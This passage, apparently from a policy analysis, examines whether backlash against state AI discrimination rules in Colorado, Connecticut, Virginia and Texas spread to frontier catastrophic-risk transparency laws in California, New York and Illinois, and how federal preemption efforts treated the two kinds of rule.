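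CBIA did object to the frontier section, although few of its members could ever train a model that large. In *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries*, it called the section "narrowly targeted" but was concerned about adding whistleblower rules for AI to the state's existing employee protections. This is close to what the spillover claim predicts, since an employers' lobby opposed a frontier rule that hardly affects employers. But CBIA's argument was about duplication and didn't mention Colorado or costs from an earlier discrimination bill. An employers' lobby might make the same objection to any whistleblower law.

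The result also goes against Leicht's warning that in a mixed bill, industry would try to strip out the frontier clauses first. The April amendment removed a safe harbor program, a technology advisory board and a section on AI and state employees' union contracts, but the frontier section survived with small changes. It may have survived because it required so little. Developers would have had more reason to fight a requirement to publish safety frameworks.

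### Virginia

Virginia's broad bill got further than Connecticut's. Both chambers passed HB 2094, which resembled Colorado's act, but Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on March 24, 2025. The libertarian magazine *Reason* approved of the veto. According to its article *Texas Could Blow Its Shot at Leading the AI Revolution*, Youngkin argued that the bill would discourage job creation and investment and punish small firms without in-house lawyers. The magazine put the compliance costs at nearly $30 million.

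A majority of Virginia's legislature had supported HB 2094 before Youngkin vetoed it. By the 2026 session, Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat, had replaced him as governor. The bill's supporters could have tried again or turned to a frontier law, but legislators put off most AI bills until 2027, according to the headline of a February 2026 report by VPM, a public broadcaster in Richmond, which Arnold & Porter cite.

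A 2026 bill, HB 797, made the more modest proposal to study *independent verification organizations*. These would be state-licensed private bodies that test AI systems against measurable standards, while state regulators set the goals and supervise the testers. Fathom, a group that promotes the model, described it in testimony on Connecticut's SB 5 and asked legislators to write it into the bill. The April amendment added the pilot program.

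A system like this could one day check whether a frontier developer has controlled the risk that its model helps someone make a weapon, but it could equally check a résumé filter for bias. HB 797 is not a catastrophic-risk rule, because it orders a study and requires nothing of any company. It is closer to the easiest option for a legislature backing away from broad harm rules, which is to order research and decide later.

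Virginia therefore doesn't support the substitution claim, even though conditions were favorable. The legislature had a full session after the veto, it could copy California's text, and the governor who vetoed HB 2094 had left office. The postponements fit the spillover claim somewhat better, because they suggest that legislators had become cautious about AI bills in general. But Virginia's sessions are short, and Trump's executive order against state AI laws was only weeks old when this one began. Legislators may have postponed the bills for lack of time, or to see what Congress or the courts would do, rather than because of HB 2094. The postponed bills can also still be taken up the following year.

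### Texas

The Texas bill shows that a harm-based rule can burden frontier developers without being about catastrophic risk. Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, filed HB 1709 just before Christmas 2024. *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill* (Meyer, 2025) explains that the bill was mainly about discrimination but applied to AI developers of any size. Developers would have had to keep detailed records of their training data and, if necessary, withdraw or disable a model when they learned that it broke the law. Fines could reach $200,000 per violation, plus up to $40,000 a day. Critics warned that the bill would in effect apply to developers outside Texas and could outlaw models like OpenAI's GPT-4o.

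Industry-friendly groups argued that discrimination laws already applied to AI. An analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose funders include Alphabet and Microsoft, said the bill would add "a third layer of regulation". Some supporters thought the bill was too weak. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns for civil liberties online, warned that a company could escape the rules by having a person rubber-stamp the software's recommendations.

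On March 14, 2025, Capriglione introduced HB 149, a much narrower bill that dropped the audits and the broad category of high-risk systems. Governor Greg Abbott signed it that June. According to Arnold & Porter, a discrimination claim under the final law requires intent, so a hiring tool that disadvantages a group by accident does not violate it. Few employers set out to discriminate with software, so the intent requirement defeats most of the purpose of a Colorado-style law.

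Frontier developers benefited along with everyone else when Texas dropped these duties, and the state did not replace them with a frontier rule. Capriglione could easily have added a short transparency section to HB 149 if he had wanted to look tough on AI companies. The provisions he kept included a state AI council, which *Reason* still attacked as the start of a bureaucracy.

*Reason* also gives the clearest example from these four states of blurring the two kinds of rule. It called HB 2094, the original Texas bill and SB 1047 "the same faulty product" and attributed all three to the multistate working group, but SB 1047 was a separate California project on catastrophic risk. A Texas legislator who relied on the article might well conclude that a frontier bill was part of the same campaign. Texas had no frontier bill to vote on, however, so the article shows only how the backlash could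 spread.

We also don't yet know what Texas will do in the session after it gave up broad harm rules. Its legislature holds regular sessions only from January to June of odd-numbered years, so the next one begins in 2027.

### Causes that these cases cannot separate

The lack of frontier transparency laws in these states is weaker evidence than it seems, because such laws are rare everywhere. Only three of the 50 states had one by October 2026, so there is about a 77 percent chance that four states picked at random would include none of them. This result would therefore be likely even if the backlash had no effect. Connecticut's whistleblower section is not very surprising either. If Connecticut counts as a fourth state with some kind of catastrophic-risk rule, there is about a 29 percent chance that four states picked at random would include at least one such state.

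The governors' attitudes are harder to rule out as an explanation. Polis and Lamont both worried about state AI regulation in general, which helped bring down the broad bills in their states and would also have made them unlikely to sign a strict frontier law. In that case, the failure of the broad bills and the absence of frontier laws have a common cause, and neither led to the other. Telling this apart from spillover would require a governor who was open to AI regulation until a discrimination law went wrong and then rejected a frontier bill, and none of these four states has had one.

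Two national events also came between the 2025 retreats and the 2026 sessions. SB 53 made a frontier law easier to write by giving legislators a model that large developers could accept. Trump's December order made any such law riskier to pass by threatening states that regulated AI. Connecticut's small frontier section could owe more to SB 53, and Virginia's postponements could owe more to the order. These events make it hard to isolate the effect of the earlier retreat in either state.

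Botero and Zweifel-Keegan listed frontier bills in six states early in the 2026 session, but none in the four states that gave up broad discrimination rules. This is weak evidence against the substitution claim, which predicts more frontier bills in states that have just retreated. It fits the spillover claim if wary legislators stop introducing such bills. But the same pattern would appear if frontier bills depend on whether a particular legislator takes an interest. Maroney, whose whistleblower section was not on the list, is an example of how much one legislator can matter.

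## Whether the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois followed a retreat

None of the four states that gave up broad discrimination rules has a frontier transparency law, but California, New York and Illinois do. If the substitution claim is right, each of these three should have backed away from a harm-based rule before passing its frontier law, and someone involved should have connected the two. If the spillover claim is right, frontier laws should pass where no backlash has built up. On the separate-causes view, the order of events should follow no particular pattern.

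### California: SB 1047, SB 53 and SB 7

SB 53 followed a retreat from a stricter frontier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed a month after it reached his desk in late August 2024. The Verge Today's *California ai safety bill 1047 vetoed gavin newsom* described SB 1047 as poised to become the strictest AI law in the country. Keen's *California Governor Signs Groundbreaking Bill on Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures* attributes the veto to "harsh pushback from Big Tech lobbyists". The backlash that shaped SB 53 was therefore against a catastrophic-risk rule, and it came largely from the industry that the rule would have covered.

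In the veto message, Newsom objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He also complained that the bill applied to large models whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings. That complaint seems to support harm-based rules more than another frontier bill. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, replied that developers of extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

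The first complaint led Newsom to ask a group of AI experts to report on frontier models, and they published their findings in late spring 2025. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, passed that September after what Lima-Strong (2025) called "a tumultuous year of negotiations" over AI rules in the state (*California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*).

Newsom (2025), in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, credited the experts with a "roadmap" and wrote that the bill built on their work. The rest of the message covers public safety, national security, California's standing in technology and the lack of federal standards, and does not mention discrimination, automated decisions or any harm-based rule. If Newsom saw SB 53 as compensation for lighter rules on employers, he probably wouldn't have said so. But the dates support his account, since he commissioned the report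 about a year before he had to decide on the harm-based bills of the 2025 session.

Of those bills, SB 7 is the best candidate for a retreat in the same session. State Senator Jerry McNerney's "No Robo Bosses Act" would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). It would also have barred them from using such systems to punish workers for unionizing or to infer their religion. A coalition letter, the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 7 (McNerney) Employment* (2025), urged Newsom to veto the bill because it covered employers of every size and even low-risk tools. Newsom vetoed it on October 13, two weeks after he signed SB 53.

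Newsom signed SB 53 before he vetoed SB 7. This weakens the substitution claim, because a veto can't cause an earlier law, but it doesn't rule the claim out. The legislature sent him SB 7 on September 19, according to Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025), so he had both bills when he signed SB 53 and may already have planned to approve one and reject the other.

His reasons for the veto make a deliberate trade less likely. According to the National Law Review, he called the restrictions "overly broad" and said the bill failed "to directly address incidents of misuse". Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act* adds that he objected to "unfocused notification requirements", which would have applied even to basic scheduling software. He also said that forthcoming rules from the California Privacy Protection Agency already covered part of the same ground, according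 to Mintz. The alternative he pointed to was therefore another harm-based rule.

Newsom also made much the same complaint about SB 7 and SB 1047, that they put the same duties on risky and harmless uses of AI. A governor who applies that standard will veto broad bills and sign narrow ones on both AI harms and catastrophic risk, and his decisions on one subject need not influence his decisions on the other.

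California's overall record is hard to call a retreat. The state had already finalized two sets of AI regulations in 2025 when Newsom vetoed SB 7, the National Law Review noted. The privacy agency had narrowed its automated-decision rules but still adopted them. Legislators then brought back much of SB 7 as SB 947. The new bill keeps the ban on relying solely on automated systems. If an employer relies mainly on one, a human reviewer must investigate independently, according to Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). The workplace act that Newsom signed in September 2026 appears to be SB 947, which would mean that any retreat marked by the veto lasted less than a year.

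### New York: two bills on the same day

New York's frontier bill and its Colorado-style bill advanced at the same time. Both chambers passed the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025 (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). The state Senate also passed S 1169, the New York AI Act, that day by 51 votes to 8 (FastDemocracy, *Relates to the development and use of certain artificial intelligence systems*). Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the Senate, voted for S 1169 then and again a year later, so he was clearly not offering frontier regulation as a replacement for rules on discrimination.

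S 1169 would have required more of companies than Colorado's original law did. Under the New York State Senate's 2026 text, a developer or deployer that failed to take reasonable care against foreseeable algorithmic discrimination would have committed an unlawful discriminatory practice. A trained person with authority to change the result would have had to review every consequential decision made with a high-risk system. Developers would generally have needed an outside audit every year, and deployers would have needed two within roughly the first eighteen months and then one every two years. According to Steptoe, people could also have sued companies directly, which Colorado never allowed.

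The Assembly never voted on S 1169. The bill died there in January 2026 and went back to the Senate, which amended it and passed it again on June 3 by 48 votes to 13. The Assembly received it that day, in the last week of the session, and Steptoe listed it as failed by August 3. Support in the Senate had slipped slightly since 2025. Colorado had replaced its own act three weeks earlier, which may have made a few senators more cautious, but the bill still passed by more than three to one, so the vote is not a good example of backlash.

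The Assembly's behavior fits the substitution claim more easily. It passed the frontier bill, RAISE, and let the discrimination bill, S 1169, die, which could look like choosing the politically easier bill. But S 1169 reached the Assembly only on the day RAISE passed, close to the end of the 2025 session. Within days the Assembly also approved a bill on automated decisions in government, according to the Queens news site QNS. That bill became a law requiring state agencies to list their automated decision tools online. So Assembly members were willing to vote for a harm-based rule, at least one that put the burden on the government rather than on private employers.

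New York's frontier law, like California's, was shaped by a retreat from a tougher version of the same law. Governor Hochul opened negotiations by proposing to replace the RAISE Act with text taken almost word for word from SB 53, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). She reportedly threatened to veto the bill otherwise. New York governors can get changes to a bill that has already passed through *chapter amendments*, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains. The governor signs the original bill, and in return the legislature passes a second bill with the agreed changes.

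Gounardes and Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor, won back several provisions, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new oversight office. Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, and the amendments on March 27, 2026. Bores said the result "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety".

Of the three frontier laws, New York's is the one for which the spillover claim is most plausible. Hochul wrote in her approval message that the original bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Governor Polis had said something similar about Colorado's discrimination law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had also cited Colorado's projected losses to argue against what was probably the New York bill. Perhaps Colorado's reputation led Hochul to ask for more concessions.

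Accounts of the negotiations suggest a more direct explanation, which is that industry lobbied for uniform state laws. Technology lobbyists argued that uniformity would let companies know what to expect, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the alignment with California as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy". Lobbyists did not need to cite a discredited discrimination law, because they could point to California's enacted frontier law, which companies had come to accept.

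Federal hostility did not stop Hochul either. She signed the law eight days after President Trump's order against state AI laws, and Berman and Oberfield called the signing "an ostensible act of defiance". She wrote on X that the federal government "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI". A fight with Trump over AI may have made the law more attractive to a Democratic governor.

The next session went the opposite way from what the substitution claim predicts. In 2026, after passing a frontier law, New York's legislators moved "from regulating AI developers to regulating how AI is used", according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*. They passed bills on present harms that would restrict chatbots for minors, ban prices based on shoppers' personal data, and make larger employers report how AI affects hiring. Hochul had until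 the end of the year to act on them. Two bills to strengthen the frontier rules failed, one on outside verification of safety frameworks and the other on minimum standards for them.

### Illinois: a harm-based rule that stayed in force

Illinois had a harm-based rule before it had a frontier law, and it kept both. Governor JB Pritzker signed HB 3773 in August 2024, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It amended the state's Human Rights Act so that employers may not use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion and firing if the effect is to discriminate against a protected group. Employers must also tell workers when they use AI for these decisions. Unlike Texas's law, HB 3773 applies whether or not the employer meant to discriminate. It doesn't require the risk programs and impact assessments that made Colorado's act contentious.

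Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026, six months after the state's AI employment rule, HB 3773, took effect. Steptoe's tracker, which covers only selected bills, shows no law weakening the employment rule in between. Illinois is therefore the clearest of the three cases against the substitution claim.

Illinois is less of a problem for the spillover claim, because HB 3773 gave employers much less to object to than Colorado's act did, so there may have been little anger to spread. But Illinois does show that a state with a harm-based rule can still pass a frontier law. The spillover claim can therefore hold only if the damage comes from harm-based rules burdensome enough to provoke a fight.

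SB 315 was one of several frontier proposals in Illinois. Steptoe lists these others, all of which failed:

- HB 4799 and SB 3312 resembled California's law and would also have set up a public computing service.
- HB 4705 and SB 3261 combined frontier safety with child protection.
- HB 3506 would have required developers to publish a risk assessment at least every 90 days.
- SB 3444 would have shielded frontier developers from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as they published safety protocols and transparency reports.

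The number of drafts suggests that several legislators, or the groups that brought them bills, were interested in frontier models for their own sake. They also disagreed about whether the law should restrain developers or protect them, which would be surprising if they just wanted to pass some AI bill.

Many harm-based proposals failed in the same session, including limits on using surveillance data to set prices or wages, several chatbot bills, and a requirement for human review when public employers make automated decisions. Most bills fail in any legislature, often without anyone backing down, so these failures alone don't show a retreat, though a supporter of the substitution claim could call them one. If every dead bill counted as a retreat, nearly every state would have retreated.

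OpenAI's endorsement of SB 315 helps explain why the bill succeeded, since the company had opposed similar bills before. According to Engine, OpenAI described the bill as a kind of "reverse federalism", in which a few large states set a standard that the rest of the market follows. That argument is about uniformity, not employers or discrimination, and it makes sense for a company that already had to comply with SB 53 and would soon have to comply with RAISE.

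OpenAI took the same position when Massachusetts considered a stricter bill, preferring that states follow Illinois. In *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, Ryan (2026) quotes Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, as saying that inconsistency between states "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion". So OpenAI's change of position seems to have depended on what the earlier frontier laws required, not on how discrimination rules were faring.

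### Massachusetts and the count since August 2026

No fourth state had enacted a frontier transparency law by early December 2026. Massachusetts was the closest. Its Senate passed an economic development bill on July 24 that included a frontier section sponsored by Senator Finegold. The House had passed its own version, without that section, by 148 votes to 2. Negotiators had still not agreed on December 3, according to Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*. The bill expires if the chambers don't pass a common text by January 5, 2027.

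Massachusetts fits the substitution claim only in part. H 97, a bill with nearly all the main duties of Colorado's original act, failed in the same legislative session in which the Senate approved the frontier section. That looks closer to substitution than anything in the three states with a frontier law. But the section is demanding, and AI companies disagree about it. It would have outside evaluators examine models for catastrophic risk every few months, which no state yet requires. Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", while OpenAI warned that the reviews would delay models useful for cyber defense.

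Ryan reports that Governor Maura Healey left such safeguards out of her own economic development proposal and was trying to attract AI companies. A legislator who only wanted to look active after dropping H 97 had easier options than a fight with OpenAI and perhaps the governor.

### Seven states in one table

The table lists these three states alongside the four that gave up broad discrimination rules. "Retreat" means officials repealed, vetoed or substantially weakened a broad harm-based rule that had been enacted or nearly enacted.

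| State | What happened to broad harm-based rules | Retreat? | Frontier transparency law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Privacy agency adopted narrowed rules in 2025; governor vetoed SB 7 | Debatable | Yes, 2025 |
| New York | Senate passed S 1169 twice; Assembly never voted | No | Yes, 2025 |
| Illinois | HB 3773 in force since January 2026 | No | Yes, 2026 |
| Colorado | Legislature replaced SB 24-205 with a lighter law | Yes | No |
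| Connecticut | SB 2 failed twice; narrower SB 5 passed in 2026 | Yes | Debatable; whistleblower protections only |
| Virginia | Governor vetoed HB 2094 | Yes | No |
| Texas | Sponsor replaced HB 1709 with a much narrower bill | Yes | No |

If California did not retreat and Connecticut's whistleblower section is too minor to count as a frontier law, then all three states without a retreat have a frontier law and none of the four with a retreat does. This would look like strong support for the spillover claim.

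The pattern in the table mostly reflects how the states were selected. Three are included because they passed a frontier law, and four because they retreated. Most states did neither, so they are left out. Without them, the table can't show how often states that have not retreated pass a frontier law.

Adding the other 43 states corrects for this. The next table shows the results under each way of classifying California and Connecticut, assuming that none of the 43 retreated.

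| Classification | Retreating states with a frontier law | Other states with a frontier law |
|---|---|---|
| California did not retreat; Connecticut's section doesn't count | 0 of 4 (0%) | 3 of 46 (7%) |
| California retreated; Connecticut's section doesn't count | 1 of 5 (20%) | 2 of 45 (4%) |
| California did not retreat; Connecticut's section counts | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 46 (7%) |
| California retreated; Connecticut's section counts | 2 of 5 (40%) | 2 of 45 (4%) |

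The direction of the result depends on two debatable cases. In the first row, retreating states are slightly less likely to have a frontier law, as the spillover claim predicts. In the last row, they are about nine times as likely to have one, which favors the substitution claim. If frontier laws were distributed among states at random, a result at least as lopsided as the last row would occur about 4.5 percent of the time. A researcher could report that as statistically significant, but the figure wouldn't have its usual meaning, because anyone who picks a row today already knows which states passed which laws.

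The first row is the easiest to defend. California ended 2025 with more harm-based regulation than it had at the start of the year, and the governor vetoed SB 7 after SB 53 had become law. Connecticut's act does not require the published frameworks and incident reports that define a frontier transparency law. On that classification, such laws are so rare that the data show almost nothing.

Even the figures for the other 43 states are uncertain. Most of the ten states on Dean Ball's early 2025 list of Colorado-style bills never enacted one. If the failure of such a bill counts as a retreat, Massachusetts and New York would both count as retreating states, and New York's frontier law would move to the other column of the table. The table would then reflect the definition of a retreat more than the effects of one.

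### Why seven states cannot settle the cause

A larger problem is that the seven states did not act independently. Hochul started from California's text. MultiState credits New York's law with helping to shape the Illinois bill, and Connecticut borrowed California's definitions. Statistically, these four states' laws are closer to one frontier law with three adaptations than to four separate decisions. California's law therefore most needs explaining, and its history includes SB 1047.

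The harm-based bills in the other four states were also related, since their authors belonged to the same multistate working group and faced similar objections from employers. Trump's December 2025 order then threatened all seven states. When states copy each other's laws and face the same federal threat, a pattern can appear across them even if no state's retreat affected its own frontier law.

State size and party control explain the same outcomes without assuming that a retreat played a part. California, New York and Illinois each have more than 10 million people, and in 2025 and 2026 Democrats held the governorship and both chambers in all three. No other state met both conditions. Texas is larger than New York but Republican, while Colorado and Connecticut are Democratic but much smaller. Size plausibly matters because OpenAI's "reverse federalism" works only if the states setting the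 standard are too big for companies to ignore.

This explanation fits all 50 states, but only because the population cutoff can be chosen after the fact. It is at least testable, and it could soon fail. Massachusetts has about seven million people, and if its legislature keeps the frontier section and Healey signs it, population will no longer separate the states that have these laws from those that don't.

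## Whether federal opponents treat the two kinds of rule alike

If backlash against AI harm rules spreads to catastrophic-risk rules, it could do the most damage in Congress. A single clause in a federal law could override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, whereas a state legislature that turns against AI rules can reject only its own frontier bill.

Federal critics usually complain about "state AI laws" or a "patchwork", which could mean discrimination rules, frontier laws or both. A proposal can also override laws that its drafters weren't considering. For each federal move since 2025, it therefore helps to compare the state laws its supporters named with those it would have covered.

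### The 2025 moratorium

In June 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. It would have spared laws that apply to everyone, such as an ordinary fraud statute. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, writes that it would have preempted all other state AI laws and "replaced them with essentially nothing". (Charlie Bullock is a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI who works mainly on catastrophic risk.)

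The moratorium is the clearest case of federal politicians treating the two kinds of rule alike. It would have stopped Colorado from enforcing its discrimination law and blocked both New York's RAISE Act, which had just passed the legislature, and SB 53, which was still a bill. But it doesn't show that anger at Colorado had spread to frontier rules, because anyone who opposed state AI regulation on principle could have written the same text.

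The Senate rejected the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, as Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, recounted for the Washington Legal Foundation. The moratorium's breadth probably hurt its chances. It threatened state child safety laws, which have strong support in both parties, and its sponsors tried to exempt those laws only in the final version, according to *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025). A moratorium on frontier laws alone would have given child safety groups little reason to object. In this case, the more popular harm-based rules seem to have protected the frontier bills. Dean Ball had predicted something similar that February, though he was thinking of Colorado-style laws.

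### The December 2025 executive order

After Congress failed to act, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025. It directed federal agencies to sue states, withhold money from them, and look for existing federal powers that might override their laws. Trump didn't try to override the laws by the order itself, which a president generally can't do.

A draft that had leaked in November treated Colorado's discrimination law and SB 53, a frontier law, as parts of the same problem. It criticized both and dismissed the "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose a catastrophic risk. It blamed the laws on people pursuing "a fear-based regulatory capture strategy", meaning that they stoked fear of AI to get rules that favored certain companies.

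The signed order criticizes only Colorado's law and omits the earlier references to SB 53, catastrophic risk and regulatory capture. Bullock responded by lowering the chance that the administration would target SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable". Someone in the White House evidently decided that Colorado's law made a better public example. One possible reason is that SB 53 requires little that developers weren't already doing, so it's hard to present as a threat to American industry. Another is that the White House had taken national security risks from AI seriously in its own AI Action Plan five months earlier.

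The order could still reach frontier laws, because most of its instructions apply to any state AI law that officials consider burdensome.

| Instruction to federal agencies | Laws most exposed | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Justice Department sets up a task force to sue states | Both kinds | It joined xAI's suit against Colorado's act |
| The Commerce Department lists "onerous" state AI laws | Both kinds | No sign of a published list |
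| Commerce withholds some broadband money from listed states | Both kinds | Commerce had issued no policy notice by June |
| The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) considers a national disclosure standard for AI models | Frontier transparency laws | Its deadline depends on the Commerce list |
| The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains when its ban on deception overrides state laws | Discrimination rules | It proposed a statement in July |
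| White House advisers recommend a preemption law to Congress | Both kinds, but not child safety laws | They sent a framework in March |

The FCC instruction is the most direct threat to frontier laws, because a federal disclosure standard for models could replace the published frameworks and incident reports that SB 53 and the RAISE Act require. Bullock thinks those two laws were probably among its targets. The instruction is also one of the order's weakest legal tools, because the FCC regulates telecommunications services and an AI model isn't one. Lawrence Spiwak, who strongly supports preemption, called stretching the Communications Act this far "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

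So far, federal agencies have used the order only against discrimination rules. This may not show that they distinguish the two kinds of rule, because the law gave them reasons to start with Colorado even if they disliked both equally. xAI had already sued Colorado, so the Justice Department could join an existing case. Frontier laws offered no such opportunity. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had argued that proposals like the RAISE Act unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce. However, the Supreme Court ruled in 2023, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, that a state law generally survives this kind of challenge unless it deliberately favors local businesses. The RAISE Act doesn't favor New York companies over Californian ones, and Bullock expected it to survive.

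### The letter about Colorado and New York

In February 2026, Republican Representatives Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York asked Commerce to put both kinds of rule on its list. Their letter, released by the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans (2026), named Colorado's discrimination act, New York's RAISE Act and a New York City law that makes employers check hiring tools for bias, and called all three examples of "conflicting, burdensome, and imprudent state regulations".

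Evans and Langworthy gave different reasons for opposing the frontier law and the discrimination laws, although the frontier law appears between the other two as if all three had the same faults. That grouping alone would fit the spillover claim. They accused Colorado of confusing "businesses of all sizes" and cited a projected loss of 40,000 jobs. They objected that the RAISE Act would slow innovation and make New York a national regulator of AI development. Two U.S. Chamber of Commerce officials had come close to using Colorado's projected job losses against New York in November 2025, but Evans and Langworthy did not.

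They wrote the letter as members "whose home states have enacted new regulations", so they listed the laws of Colorado and New York. That would also explain why they left out California's SB 53, the obvious companion to New York's RAISE Act.

The letter does show how loosely opponents can describe a frontier law, because it makes the RAISE Act seem much more burdensome than it is. Evans and Langworthy told Commerce that the act requires annual audits, although New York's legislators had removed mandatory outside evaluation. They cited a press release from May 2025, a month before the legislature passed the bill. For the claim that the act would slow innovation, they relied on a coalition letter that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute had published that same month.

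### The list that Commerce owed

Commerce was supposed to publish its list by March 11, 2026. Better sources contradict the several websites that say it did. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* reported in April that Commerce had missed the date, and the Washington Legal Foundation article still described the list as unpublished on June 22. That article also treated Colorado's replacement act as unsigned five weeks after the governor had signed it, so its information on Commerce may also have been a few weeks old. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), a review of the year's federal moves dated November 29, doesn't mention a list.

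The missing list would have been the best direct test of how the administration ranks the two kinds of rule. If Commerce had named SB 53 and the RAISE Act along with Colorado's law, California and New York could have lost some of their broadband funding. More than $21 billion is at stake nationally.

The threat could have worked without a list, though mostly in states that opponents of AI regulation would not think of first. Two conservative analysts whom Bullock quotes pointed out in 2025 that rich states like California and New York can afford to lose broadband money, while small rural states can't. Democratic politicians may even gain from defying Trump. The order was therefore more likely to discourage new frontier bills in Republican states than to undo the existing laws. Bullock thought states had a decent chance of winning a lawsuit over the money, but that a delay of some years might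 be enough to deter legislators anyway.

White House staff also applied pressure more directly, calling legislators in Republican states to seek changes to AI bills the administration disliked, according to Axios. Axios did not name the bills, but Utah's HB 286 would be the most informative case if it was among them. It combined frontier transparency rules with child protection duties, and Utah, a Republican state, had never passed a law like Colorado's. Opposition to HB 286 would mean that the administration objected to frontier rules even when they came with the most popular kind of harm-based rule. It would not be good evidence of spillover, though, because no discrimination law had gone wrong in Utah first.

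### The FTC's theory about accurate AI

The FTC's proposal is the best evidence that some federal opponents object specifically to discrimination rules. On July 1, 2026, its commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement about "the suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. The FTC argues that a state discrimination law may push a developer to alter a model's accurate outputs so that they treat groups more equally, and that the developer would then be deceiving its customers. Federal law bans deceptive business practices, so under this theory the ban would override the state law wherever the two conflict.

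Suppose a lender's model predicts that applicants from one neighborhood default more often, and most of those applicants belong to a protected group. Under the FTC's theory, a state that makes the model's developer liable for the resulting gap in loans is pressuring the developer to hide an accurate prediction.

Bullock had rejected this argument when the executive order first outlined it. Colorado's original law covered only differences in treatment or impact that were already unlawful, and none of its duties required an AI system to produce a false output. A company could also avoid deceiving anyone by telling customers what it had changed. As far as Bullock could find, the FTC had never before used its authority over deceptive practices to override a state civil rights law.

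The theory hardly applies to a frontier transparency law. Publishing a safety framework or reporting an incident gives a developer no reason to change the output its model gives a loan officer. A federal official who wanted to challenge all state AI laws would not have chosen this theory.

The FTC complained in its proposed statement that even Colorado's lighter replacement act "poses many of the same concerns", according to Arnold & Porter. It objected to the liability provisions, which apply existing discrimination law to automated decisions. This suggests that the FTC's commissioners object to the aim of such rules as well as to their cost. SB 53 is a frontier law with a different aim, so softening or strengthening Colorado's act would probably do little to change their view of it. The comment period closed on July 31, and the statement was still a proposal in late November.

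### The Great American AI Act

While the agencies targeted discrimination rules, Congress turned to frontier laws. On June 4, 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and had spent months looking for a Democrat to back a preemption bill.

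The draft copies parts of California's SB 53 almost word for word, including its revenue threshold, its casualty and damage thresholds for catastrophic risk, and its deadlines for reporting incidents. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft goes further than the California law. Federally licensed private auditors would check each large developer twice a year and judge whether its safety framework was good enough. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

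In return, the bill would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. A document from Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The document also listed a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarks. States could still regulate how companies use AI.

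Supporters of the spillover claim can cite the draft's ban on state frontier laws, which grew out of two years of warnings by critics of Colorado's law about a patchwork of state rules. But Obernolte, who had once backed a moratorium with no federal duties attached, was now offering a frontier transparency law as part of the bargain, which supporters of the substitution claim can cite. Both readings are accurate because the bargain would stop states from passing their own frontier laws while adding federal requirements for developers.

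Choosing between them depends partly on how many harm-based rules the draft would have overridden. Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) concluded that the draft would leave much of the state patchwork intact. If so, Congress would mainly have replaced state frontier laws with a stronger federal one. That isn't substitution in the usual sense, where a frontier law replaces harm-based rules.

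Bullock expected courts to read the draft more broadly. If Congress bars states from regulating how developers build a model, a state might instead ban the sale of any model built the wrong way. Courts tend to reject such workarounds. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that slaughterhouses had treated inhumanely, and the Supreme Court held that the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses in a way federal law did not allow. By the same logic, federal law would override a state law on using AI if developers could comply only by training their models differently. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly override Colorado's replacement act, Texas's AI law and some of California's rules on automated decisions. On this reading, the bargain looks much more like substitution, with a frontier law replacing harm-based rules.

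Trahan cited a separate cause, writing that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her to support the bill. Without Mythos, Obernolte might still have been looking for a Democratic partner.

### Safety groups rejected the trade

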